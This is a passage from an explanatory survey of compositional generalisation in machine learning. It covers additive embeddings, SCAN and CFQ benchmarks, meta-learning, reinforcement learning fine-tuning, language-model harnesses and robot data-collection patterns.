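| FunnySprites | ViT | 93% | 60,000 | 66.0% |
| FunnySprites | ViT | 93% | 120,000 | 57.3% |

On the coloured digits, doubling the number of combinations halved the images in each from 1,500 to 750, yet ResNet-50's error fell from 34% to 5%. Doubling the number of FunnySprites images did not help the transformer. Accuracy also rose with the number of values when $k$ stayed the same, even though a smaller share of the combinations was covered. With two combinations per value, ten values cover 20% of the grid, while three values cover 67%.

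### Adding vectors inside the network

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, and a final layer reads the answer from that. An embedding is *linearly factorised* if it is the sum of one vector per factor value. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for red, (4, 0) for green, (0, 1) for the digit 0 and (0, 3) for the digit 2. The embeddings are then:

| | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
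| **red** | (1, 1) | (1, 3) |
| **green** | (4, 1) | (4, 3) |

If green twos are missing from training, a classifier can still learn from the other three cells that zeros have a second coordinate of 1 and twos have a second coordinate of 3. With a boundary halfway between them, at 2, it correctly classifies the green two at (4, 3).

Suppose instead that the network places green twos at (4, 1.5). A classifier trained on all four cells could put its boundary at 1.25 and make no errors, so the digit can still be decoded from the embedding. But the classifier trained on three cells puts its boundary at 2 and classifies every green two as a zero. A factor can therefore be easy to decode from an embedding even when a classifier trained on some combinations fails on a new one.

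Uselis and colleagues measured both properties as they added combinations. For additivity, they used $R^2$, the share of the variation between embeddings that the sums account for.

| Combinations in training | Embeddings | Accuracy on missing combinations |
|---|---|---|
| under 10% | a classifier trained on all combinations reads the factors with under 80% accuracy | about chance |
| 25% to 75% | such a classifier is almost perfect, and additive structure starts to appear | 60% to 80% |
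| over 75% | $R^2$ is above 0.8, and vectors of different factors are nearly at right angles | over 90% on most datasets |

Additive structure and accuracy rose together in these experiments, but that alone does not show that one caused the other. The researchers do prove that if an encoder (the part of the network that produces the embedding) is perfectly additive, two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that is right on all the rest. With ten values per factor, that means 20 of the 100 combinations.

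The proof averages the embeddings in each seen cell. Every average is the sum of a vector for the first factor and a vector for the second, which gives $2n$ equations for $2n$ unknown vectors. Solving them gives the vectors, and adding the two vectors for any missing cell gives its embedding. The theorem also requires the vectors to be independent enough to separate the two factors again, which is impossible when the factors have too many values for the embedding's dimension.

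(The paper describes the $2n$ equations as independent, but only $2n - 1$ of them are. One could add the same vector to every colour and subtract it from every digit without changing any sum. The proof elsewhere assumes that each factor's vectors average to zero, which removes this freedom, so the conclusion survives.)

The theorem applies to a classifier trained on top of an encoder that already represents missing combinations additively. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch developed strongly additive embeddings only after seeing more than three quarters of the combinations. Training on fewer combinations therefore works only if the encoder learned the additive structure from other data, so pretrained models are the natural place to look for it.

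### Classifiers on frozen encoders

Uselis and colleagues applied the method from the proof to CLIP, two versions of DINO (trained on images without labels or captions) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They left the encoders unchanged and recovered the vectors from two combinations per value. With the best encoder for each dataset, accuracy on missing combinations was over 90% for at least one factor. CLIP did best on colours, and the newer DINO model did best on shape, size and orientation. No encoder was perfect on both factors in every dataset.

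The researchers also trained ordinary classifiers on the frozen embeddings. The table gives accuracy on missing combinations in FunnySprites, first for a linear classifier and then for a small network.

| Encoder | 25% of combinations in training | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 79% / 82% |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 60% / 67% | 71% / 80% | 76% / 88% | 80% / 92% |
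| DINO, large transformer | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 95% |
| CLIP, large transformer | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 84% |

Averaged across datasets, every pretrained encoder did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, but all the encoders still needed many combinations in the training data. Camposampiero and colleagues had found that a ResNet-101 pretrained on ImageNet did worse than one trained from scratch, but they fine-tuned the whole network, which may have overwritten useful structure. They also did not use the test images to decide when to stop training.

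### What generalisation requires of an embedding

Additive embeddings are sufficient for generalisation, but a network might also succeed in some other way. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that under certain conditions no other way exists. They consider a fixed encoder with a classifier trained on top, and ask for three properties:

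- *Divisibility* means that the classifier has room for every combination. Some region of the embedding space must produce the answer "green and 2", even if no training image falls there.
- *Transferability* means that the classifier is right on every combination after training on any of the permitted sets of combinations. This implies divisibility.
- *Stability* means that retraining on a different permitted set leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, for every input.

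The main theorem covers factors with two values each. If all three properties hold, the embedding $z_c$ of a combination $c = (c_1, \ldots, c_k)$, where $k$ is now the number of factors, must be a sum,

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i, c_i},$$

and the change from one value to the other must be at right angles for different factors:

$$(u_{i,1} - u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1} - u_{j,0}) \quad \text{for } i \neq j.$$

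In the table of four embeddings, turning red into green adds (3, 0) and turning 0 into 2 adds (0, 2), so both conditions hold.

The classifier must be linear and trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. When a straight boundary can separate the data, this training tends towards the boundary with the widest margin (the greatest distance to the nearest examples). The theorem holds under either of two rules for which training sets are permitted. The first permits every set of $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations, just over half the grid, which is the smallest size that guarantees both values of every factor appear. The second permits sets made up of one starting combination and the $k$ combinations that differ from it in a single factor. For ten factors, the first rule requires 513 of the 1,024 combinations and the second only 11.

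With two factors, both rules permit any three of the four cells, as in the Waterbirds experiments. The proof is easiest to follow in this case:

1. Train on red 0, green 0 and red 2. The red 2 is the only two, so it must lie exactly on the edge of the margin. With other choices of three cells, each of the other cells is in turn the only example of its digit.
2. Stability makes the digit classifier the same every time. All four cells must therefore lie on the edge of the same margin, and changing the colour cannot change the digit score.
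3. The widest-margin boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line from the only two to the segment between the zeros. Comparing two training sets shows that this line must run from red 2 to red 0, which differ only in the digit.
4. The same holds for green, and the two lines have the same length and direction. Changing the digit therefore adds the same vector in either colour. Since changing the colour does not affect the digit score, the colour vector is at right angles to the digit vector.

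The converse also holds in this setting, so additive and orthogonal embeddings guarantee all three properties. These embeddings need not be large. The proven lower bound is one dimension per factor, however many values each factor has, so a shortage of dimensions is not an obvious reason for failure. If each value's score can take only two levels, one for a match and one for a mismatch, the encoder needs more dimensions, at least 91 for ten factors with ten values each.

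### How much depends on stability

The theorem relies heavily on stability, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealisation. Suppose green 2 in the earlier example moved from (4, 3) to (4.5, 3). The embeddings would no longer be additive, because changing red to green would add 3 to the first coordinate for zeros and 3.5 for twos. Leaving out each of the four cells in turn gives four widest-margin classifiers for colour and four for digit. All eight are right on the cell left out, so transferability holds here even though additivity doesn't.

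Only stability fails, because the digit boundary depends on which pairing is missing from training. The boundary is horizontal at a height of 2 without green 2, but without red 2 it slopes, reaching a height of about 2.8 where the red digits lie. The first classifier therefore labels an untidy red 2 at (1, 2.5) as a 2, while the second labels it as a 0. Both still classify the standard red 2 at (1, 3) correctly.

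The "requires" in the paper's title therefore applies to an encoder whose classifiers agree exactly after retraining, which is more than most users need. Small departures from additivity can be harmless, but large ones cause errors. For example, moving green 2 to (4.7, 3) makes the classifier trained without red 2 misread it as a zero. An approximate version of the theorem might thus be true, and the researchers suggest looking for one. It would have to assume more than accuracy, because they give counterexamples in which straight boundaries in a plane perfectly separate every value of two factors, yet the embeddings are not additive, however many values there are.

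The theorem is also limited to the case where the encoder stays fixed and only the classifier is retrained. A real encoder is trained once, on one collection of images, and the missing combinations may affect the encoder itself.

### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing encoders match the theory. They tested many versions of CLIP, SigLIP (which also learns from images and captions) and DINO on dSprites, MPI3D and rendered animals against different backgrounds. They kept only the part of each embedding that linear classifiers used to predict the factors, and rescaled it so that a few large directions could not dominate. Most of these factors have more than two values, so the tests use a natural extension of the theorem, though the researchers have not proved that extension.

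The additive sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. The trained encoders scored higher than the baseline on every dataset, but far below the 100% that exact additivity would give.

The results for right angles were closer to the theory. The cosine similarity (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones) between changes in different factors averaged 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained encoders and 0.32 in an untrained one. Changes within the same factor were much more alike, at 0.53 to 0.55. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are often nearly perpendicular, so the untrained encoder is an important baseline.

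Encoders with more additive embeddings also generalised better. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on a different 10%. Accuracy rose with $R^2$ on all three datasets, and the pattern persisted when they varied the share used for training from 0.1% to 99.9%. However, this is a correlation across encoders, and better encoders might score higher on both measures for some other reason. $R^2$ is also awkward to use as a practical check because it requires estimating each factor's vector by averaging over all combinations, including those that someone worried about combination shift would not have.

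### The case for scale

Redhardt reports that increasing the amount of data and the size of the model leads standard neural networks to generalise to new combinations of task components, but only if the training distribution covers the space of tasks well enough. This condition is close to what Uselis and colleagues mean by diversity, so the result may not contradict the claim that quantity does not help.

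The two claims also concern different ways of adding data. The grid experiments added more images of the same cells, while a larger web collection also brings new combinations. Some of the benefit of scale may therefore come from filling empty cells, which removes combination shift without making a network better at handling it.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tried to separate these effects by testing CLIP on combinations of objects that they found individually in its training data but never all together. They started with 945 nouns from the captions of Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, two standard sets of photographs, and selected test examples separately for each model. The model had to place the right photograph for a caption, or the right caption for a photograph, among its top ten choices.

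Models trained on five collections, ranging from about 3 million to 400 million images, did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for photographs. They did slightly worse on new combinations when searching for captions.

Success depended on how often the individual objects occurred in training. Wiedemer and colleagues summarised this with the geometric mean, which for two objects is the square root of the product of their frequencies. An object seen a million times and another seen 100 times have a geometric mean of 10,000. Raising it to about 32,000 would take nine million more images of the common object or 900 more of the rare one. They therefore conclude that rare objects limit performance and recommend balancing the training data. The relationship held for every type of model and image collection they tested, including a collection of synthetic images.

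This is the best evidence in favour of scale, but the task is fairly easy. A model may be able to find a photograph of a dog beside a trombone by recognising only the trombone, if few other photographs contain one. Placing two objects side by side also changes neither of them much, whereas a drawing style changes every part of an object. Kempf and colleagues found a clear drop in performance on unseen pairs of style and class. Wiedemer and colleagues expect their result to extend to other simple pairs, such as an object and its background, in scenes with one object, but they are less confident about scenes where a model must work out which attribute belongs to which object.

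### Was the combination really absent?

Nobody can check 400 million images by hand, so claims about missing combinations depend on automatic searches. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present only if the caption named it and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. Requiring both reduces false detections but misses objects that the caption does not mention, so a combination with a count of zero may still have occurred.

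The chance of such a mistake depends on how often the search succeeds. Suppose a pair occurs in 20 training images and the search has a 5% chance of detecting each occurrence. It will miss all 20 about 36% of the time. With a 50% chance of detecting each one, it would miss them all about once in a million searches. The chance of detection is probably lowest for background objects, which captions often omit. Caption searches classified 89% to 98% of the test examples as new combinations, compared with 17% to 44% for photograph searches. The researchers attribute the difference to background objects that captions mention inconsistently.

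A count of zero also means different things for short and long lists of objects. A photograph of a dog, a ball and a bench counts as new if no training image contained all three, even if every pair was common. In Camposampiero and colleagues' terms, a photograph like this shares two of its three values with a training example, so it is one of the easier kinds of new combination.

Searching captions alone is simpler but less reliable. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, Uselis and colleagues found that most of the noun-adjective pairings they checked never occurred in the captions. Rare or absent pairings included "tiny seat" and "melted apple". But a caption may not mention that a seat is tiny, so a pairing missing from the captions may still appear in the images.

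The tests on frozen encoders also don't establish whether large pretrained models can handle new combinations. They withhold combinations from the classifier, but the pretraining data for encoders such as DINO and CLIP may have included many pictures like those in the tests. Only training from scratch on a controlled dataset guarantees that a combination is new, and researchers can rarely afford to do that at the scale of the largest models.

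### Generating images of unseen combinations

Image generators face the same problem in reverse, since they must produce a picture from a given combination. According to *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can produce objects absent from their training data. But they also fail unpredictably on combinations that seem no harder. For example, a model asked for an object in a new colour may change the background or the lighting instead.

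Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models from scratch on simple rendered shapes, so they knew exactly which combinations, such as pairs of colour and shape, were missing from the training data. They varied the share of combinations included and the number of images of each. Models trained on many combinations with a few images of each did better than models trained on few combinations with many images of each. This agrees with the results for classifiers, although the task is quite different.

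The models still struggled with values they had not seen in training. A model trained on pictures of two to seven circles produced the right number only 52.5% of the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images did not clearly change performance on such requests. When one requested value was outside the training range, the models usually still got the others right, but an unfamiliar position could also make an object's size, rotation or shape wrong.

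Redhardt finds that the success of the linear readout described earlier also correlates with whether a text-to-image model fails to combine concepts it knows.

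## Commands built from familiar words

It is hard to prove that a combination is new when images come from the web. It is easier with an artificial language, because researchers can generate every possible sentence from its grammar and choose which ones a network sees. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in such a language that a network must translate into sequences of actions. For example, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK.

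In SCAN's best-known test, the training data contain "jump" only as a one-word command, while the other verbs appear in every construction. The network must then carry out "jump twice". The idea comes from a 1988 argument by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, which SCAN tests experimentally. People who understand "John saw Mary" also understand "Mary saw John", but Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that there is no reason to expect the same of neural networks.

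### One verb with a single example

Part of the "jump" test fits on a small grid:

| | alone | twice | left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **walk** | WALK | WALK WALK | LTURN WALK |
| **run** | RUN | RUN RUN | LTURN RUN |
| **jump** | JUMP | missing | missing |

A learner that assumes all verbs combine in the same way can fill the gaps by replacing WALK with JUMP. As with the green twos, the training data cannot confirm this assumption. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that a network may lack evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking.

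Many SCAN commands also join two parts with "and" or "after". In "run and jump", "jump" is the second verb, a position it never occupies in training. This is combination shift only if "jump" counts as the same value in both positions, which people take for granted but a network has to learn.

Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read and write sequences one item at a time. The table shows the highest average accuracy any version reached on each test.

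| Commands left out of training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| a random 20% | 99.8% |
| all longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| all longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |
| all commands that need more than 22 actions | 20.8% |

"Turn left" was much easier than "jump" because its action also occurs in other commands. A network that has learned "walk left" has already produced LTURN as part of a sequence, but it has only produced JUMP by itself.

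Even the success with "turn left" did not look like the use of a rule. One typical network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another command.

The networks' representations help explain the failure with "jump". In one network, the representation of "run" had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with that of "look", but the closest match for "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The network did not represent "jump" as similar to the other verbs, so what it learned about them did not transfer to "jump".

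More examples helped gradually, though someone who knew the rule would not need any. With 8 different longer "jump" commands in training, the best network for this test was right on 38% of the others. With 16 it was right on 78%, and with 32 on 88%.

SCAN's creators criticised their own findings and added new splits in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018). In one split, a network must carry out "jump around right" after seeing "jump", "around" and "right" in other commands. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks generalised considerably better on the new splits, but SCAN's creators still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose. Later in 2018, *Jump to better conclusions* argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

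### Why longer outputs are a different problem

The last row of the table is SCAN's length split. The training commands need at most 22 actions, and the test commands need 24 to 48. For example, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" needs 25 actions. This command is a new combination because some of its parts never occurred together in training, but it also needs more actions than any training command. The test therefore resembles asking an image generator for nine circles when it has seen at most seven.

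To test whether the networks were simply stopping too early, Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the correct number of actions. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping at the wrong point accounted for a large part of its errors, but not all of them.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument relied on both systematicity, the ability to rearrange familiar parts, and productivity, the ability to keep building longer expressions. The "jump" split tests systematicity, while the length split mainly tests productivity. A model can improve at one ability without improving at the other.

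### Keeping the parts fixed and changing the combinations

The "jump" split changes the combinations, but it also makes "jump" behave differently from every other verb in training. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, designed a way to control for this. They call the basic parts of a sentence *atoms* and the ways of putting them together *compounds*. They argue that a good test keeps the frequencies of atoms nearly the same in training and testing while making the frequencies of compounds as different as possible.

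To measure the difference between two sets of frequencies, let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in training and $q_k$ its share in the test. The divergence is

$$D = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

The divergence is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when training and testing have nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. With the small value for compounds, the divergence depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often.

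Suppose each question combines a pattern ("Who … ?" or "Did … ?") with a verb ("direct" or "produce"). The table shows two possible training sets and one test set, with invented shares.

| Compound | Training set A | Training set B | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who + direct | 50% | 49% | 0% |
| Did + produce | 50% | 49% | 0% |
| Who + produce | 0% | 1% | 50% |
| Did + direct | 0% | 1% | 50% |

Each pattern and each verb makes up half of every column, so the atom divergence is 0 for both training sets. The compound divergence is 1 for set A and $1 - 2 \times 0.01^{0.1} \times 0.5^{0.9}$, or about 0.32, for set B. The 1% shares lower the divergence substantially, so the measure separates rare cells from empty ones. With $\alpha = 0.5$, set B would have a divergence of 0.86 and look almost as hard as set A.

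Keysers and colleagues applied this measure to Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), their dataset of 239,357 questions, mostly about films, which a model has to translate into database queries. The atoms are the rules that generated the questions and queries, and the compounds are groups of rules applied together. In the hardest splits, the atom divergence was 0.02 and the compound divergence was about 0.7, so the training and test sets still shared some compounds.

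Three types of network, including two transformers, were right on more than 97% of questions when the data was split randomly. On the hardest splits they averaged 15% to 19%, despite having about 96,000 training examples. A common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, the best network left out "female" when given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?", where M3 stands for a name.

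The hardest test questions also tended to have longer queries than the training questions. But across splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained only 11% to 22%. CFQ is therefore a purer, though imperfect, test of new combinations than SCAN's length split.

### Training with changing word meanings

Six years after introducing SCAN, Lake and Baroni nearly eliminated the errors on the "jump" split. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), they used an ordinary transformer but trained it differently. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality, divides training into many short episodes, each with a few translated commands and a new command for the network to translate.

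In most episodes, the researchers shuffled the meanings of the basic words. "Jump" might mean RUN in one episode and LOOK in the next, so memorising its meaning did not help. The network had to find the meaning in the examples and apply it to the new command. In the final test, the words had their original meanings, and one of the examples showed that "jump" means JUMP.

| SCAN split | Errors with ordinary training | Errors with meta-learning |
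|---|---|---|
| "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |

The shuffling adds the assumption missing from the original test, that the basic words are interchangeable, so the network practises "jump twice" with many meanings. The shuffling can even turn "walk twice", WALK WALK, into "jump twice", JUMP JUMP, which happens about one time in 36 if both shuffles are uniform over six items. The method therefore fills the empty cells with altered examples, as equivariant disentangled transformation did for coloured digits. These examples are correct because SCAN's verbs really are interchangeable.

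The method did not help with length, and the network got every test command in SCAN's length split wrong. It also failed completely on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a test of converting English sentences into logical form. Lake and Baroni say that the method works when a test episode resembles the training episodes, even if it contains a new command.

The researchers also compared a network with people on an invented language, in which some words, such as "dax", stand for coloured circles and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The 25 participants answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The network, which was trained partly on imitations of human errors, was correct 82.4% of the time when they sampled its answers.

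### The main objection

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, object that success on a few test commands does not show that the network has learned the rules. They tested the version that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic on 100 other commands, using the same examples. The network got 51 right and 25 wrong however the researchers assigned words to colours. Whether it answered the other 24 correctly depended on the assignment.

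One failure involved a command of the form "A surround B after B thrice". The correct answer is BBBABA, because "thrice" gives BBB, "surround" gives ABA and "after" reverses their order. The network gave this answer 46% of the time, and 70% of its answers were acceptable if a second reading of the command is allowed. Its accuracy varied with the colour of B, from 16% for yellow to 62% for green. Shuffling the order of the examples, as Lake had suggested, raised the overall figures to 64% and 86%.

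Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed the operations. The original training included operations that output two to eight circles, and the network could not learn to repeat a circle once or nine times. These tests involve new values rather than new combinations, so the 25 failed commands are better evidence about combination shift. The researchers did not test people on the new commands. People might also find some of them confusing, but they are unlikely to do worse with yellow.

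*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also reports commands that the network fails on. It adds that one network with compositional skills would not refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network could be built to behave systematically. A training method that reliably produced such networks would be a stronger reply. On the evidence so far, meta-learning reliably solves a narrow set of substitutions but is much less reliable outside that set.

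### Rewarding complete answers

Language models already trained on much of the web start with an advantage. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) compared two ways of training Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have seven and eight billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce each piece of the correct output, while reinforcement learning rewards it based on its whole answer.

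The reinforcement learning began with a short period of supervised training. The model then produced eight answers to each training question, and each answer received a reward $r_i$. The training signal was

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. If two answers are right and earn 1 while the other six earn 0, the right ones get a signal of about +1.7 and the wrong ones −0.6. Training makes the first kind more likely and the second kind less likely. A second version gave partial credit for using the right actions and for arranging them in the right pattern.

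The table shows accuracy on the test sets after supervised training, then after reinforcement learning with the simple reward and with partial credit.

| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0% / 71.5% / 70.7% | 78.1% / 79.1% / 78.8% |
| COGS | 81.1% / 83.9% / 82.9% | 82.1% / 83.2% / 83.2% |
| CFQ, average of the hardest splits | 81.1% / 83.1% / 83.9% | 78.7% / 80.5% / 80.8% |
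| SCAN, length | 11.9% / 18.5% / 23.4% | 18.4% / 22.7% / 21.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped in every case, but the gains on new combinations were only one to three points. These are averages of three runs, reported without margins of error, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. The improvement since 2019 is larger. Networks from that year scored under 20% on the same CFQ splits, while pretrained models score about 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. Yet despite their size and pretraining, both models did worse on "turn left" than the best small recurrent network did in 2017, though the training procedures differed.

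Fu and Liu also counted a question as solved if any of ten sampled answers was right. By this measure, Llama solved 83.3% of the questions in one CFQ split after supervised training and 83.4% to 83.6% after reinforcement learning. On SCAN's length split, the figure moved from 23.8% to at most 24.4%. Reinforcement learning thus mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

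Length remains the hardest part. On the length split, Llama's answers matched the correct pattern in 92% of positions, but only 23% of the answers were completely right. A small error rate per action is enough to spoil most sequences of 24 or more actions. Reinforcement learning helped most on commands of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training range.

### Moving the composition into a program

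Another approach leaves some of the composition to ordinary code. A *harness* is the software around a language model that controls what text the model receives and what happens to its output. *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) studies a harness called a recursive language model (RLM), which stores a long input outside the model's prompt. The model writes code that splits the input into pieces, sends each piece to a new language model call and combines the answers.

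Suppose the task is to sort thousands of questions by topic. If the list becomes eight times as long, the code repeats its loop more often, but each call still receives a short list of a familiar kind. The researchers call such a task "locally in-distribution". The approach resembles Lake and Baroni's 2017 suggestion to give a network separate functions for words such as "twice" and let it learn how to apply them.

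Most of the experiments test longer inputs or new subjects, but one comes closer to testing new combinations by chaining tasks together. The researchers selected 87 tasks that their trained model, RLM-27B, solved 97.5% of the time on average. The starting model, Qwen3.8-27B, solved them 57.7% of the time. The researchers then built 2,000 different chains, each joining four tasks at random. The model had two attempts at each task and had to solve it to receive the next.

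The table shows how often each model completed all four tasks. *Delegating* means solving one task, then starting a new copy of the harness with an empty history for the rest.

| Model | Standard harness | Told to delegate | Trained to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.3% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| RLM-27B | 55.2% | 47.2% | 77.5% |

If combining the tasks made no difference, RLM-27B would complete at least $0.975^4$, or about 90%, of the chains. It completed 55.2%, so it did substantially worse when it had to combine tasks that it could do separately. The true benchmark may be a little below 90%, because the researchers chose tasks that the model had already solved. Training the model to delegate recovered more than half of the loss, but merely telling it to delegate made it perform worse. Delegation did not help the original model, which was unreliable on the separate tasks.

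The paper's headline result covers eight difficult tests with long inputs, on which RLM-27B averaged 58.5, compared with 46.1 for Qwen3.8-27B in the same harness and 30.5 without a harness. The reported 26.9% improvement is relative to the 46.1 average, a difference of 12.4 points. To create the training data, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples of each test and invent tasks with similar solutions. When they instead trained Qwen3.8-27B by reinforcement learning on short versions of other tasks, its average rose by only 2.4 points. The harness makes it easier to reuse a way of dividing up a task, but the model still has to learn a suitable one.

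### Combinations the model may already know

In SCAN, "jump twice" is guaranteed to be new only to a network trained from scratch. A language model's pretraining data contains "jump", "twice" and probably "jump twice" in ordinary English. It may also include SCAN itself, which has been public for years. As with large image models, a combination left out of fine-tuning may still have appeared in pretraining.

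*ORDER* (2026), a benchmark set in a fictional world, argues that modern language models succeed on SCAN because its rules appear in their pretraining text. That is plausible for words such as "twice", but it fits poorly with Fu and Liu's results on the length split, where models that presumably know what "twice" means still fail on most commands. Knowing the rules is evidently not enough to apply them accurately over long sequences.

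Contamination also affects the comparison on CFQ. The rise from under 20% to about 80% could come from larger networks, a general skill at combining words, or exposure to similar questions and queries, and Fu and Liu's experiments cannot separate these causes. Their comparison between training methods is more reliable because both methods start from the same pretrained model, but reinforcement learning could still just be better at bringing out what the model learned in pretraining.

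One remedy is to invent the meanings of words. Lake and Baroni used words such as "dax" and changed their meanings between episodes, so a model could not recall them from memory. GPT-4 got 58% of these tasks right in 2023, according to Goodale and Mascarenhas. *ORDER* instead uses objects with ordinary colours, shapes, sizes and textures, which a model can recognise, but has them interact according to fictional physical rules. With five possible relations between objects, there are 2,025 configurations.

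Invented rules make it unlikely that a model has memorised the answers, but it has still learned from billions of sentences how words such as "twice" and "after" modify the words around them. This knowledge is a legitimate advantage when the test is meant to show whether a model can cope with a new task, but it invalidates a test of whether a network can learn to compose from limited data.

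## Robots in new combinations of conditions

Robots often learn a task from demonstrations that a person records by steering the arm. Each demonstration takes time, so nobody can record every combination of objects, positions and surroundings. But the designer can choose which combinations to record, whereas people who build datasets from the web mostly take what they find.

### Counting the recordings

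Suppose a robot must pick up four kinds of fork from tables of four heights. *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization* (Gao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares several patterns for choosing which combinations to record. The grid shows three of them: the L, the staircase (S) and the diagonal (D).

| | Height 1 | Height 2 | Height 3 | Height 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
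| **Fork 1** | L, S, D | L | L | L |
| **Fork 2** | L, S | S, D | | |
| **Fork 3** | L | S | S, D | |
| **Fork 4** | L | | S | S, D |

The L varies one factor at a time from a base combination. The staircase also changes one factor at a time, but keeps each change before making the next. The diagonal changes every factor at once. The savings grow quickly with more factors:

| Pattern | Combinations, two factors | Combinations, five factors | Recordings for five factors, ten per combination |
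|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 16 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| L or staircase | 7 | 16 | 160 |
| Diagonal | 4 | 4 | 40 |

For five factors with four values each, 16 is also the minimum number of combinations needed under the additive energies described in the Waterbirds section. The diagonal has fewer than 16 and can't separate the effect of a fork from the effect of its height.

### The kitchen experiments of 2024

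Gao and colleagues first compared the patterns on two simulated tasks, picking up an object and opening a door. They varied the object's texture and position, the table's texture, the camera's position and the distracting objects, with ten values for each. When only two factors varied, all three patterns came close to the full grid's performance with the same number of demonstrations. The diagonal may have done well because a robot can ignore some of these factors, such as the table's texture. When all five varied, only the staircase substantially outperformed randomly chosen combinations.

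The researchers then trained a real robot arm to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied the fork's type and position, the container, the table height and the table texture, with four values each. For both the L and the staircase, they recorded ten demonstrations of each of the 16 combinations.

The test of the L used 90 new combinations, each with two factors changed at once. The policy (the network that turns camera images into movements) succeeded on 59 of them when its training also included BridgeData V2, an existing collection of robot demonstrations, and on 28 when it did not. When the policy was trained on BridgeData V2 and 160 demonstrations of only the base combination, it succeeded on 22. The robot therefore needed both varied demonstrations and earlier robot data. Pretrained image encoders did not make up for leaving out BridgeData V2. On 27 of the combinations,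 a policy built on one frozen encoder succeeded twice and a policy built on another never succeeded, while the policy that used BridgeData V2 succeeded 15 times.

In two other kitchens, the staircase policy succeeded in 31 of 40 trials and the L policy in 24. A policy trained without variation succeeded once. These kitchens also had unfamiliar countertops and lighting, so the trials involved both domain shift and combination shift.

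### Where varying one factor at a time breaks down

The 59 successes were unevenly spread over the pairs of factors:

| | Fork type | Container | Table height | Table texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fork position** | 8/9 | 5/9 | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| **Fork type** | | 8/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 |
| **Container** | | | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| **Table height** | | | | 4/9 |

The robot did worst on new combinations of fork position and table height. Both factors change how the arm must reach and grip, so a grip that works for a fork at one height may fail at another. The L contains moved forks at the base height and forks in the base position at other heights, but no example of gripping a moved fork on a lower table. The camera's movement with the robot may have made this harder. A fork on a lower table can appear in the same part of the picture as a nearer fork on a higher table, yet require a different reach.

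The white cup caused similar trouble. It is taller and narrower than the other containers and needs a different placing movement, which the robot combined poorly with changes in fork position or table height.

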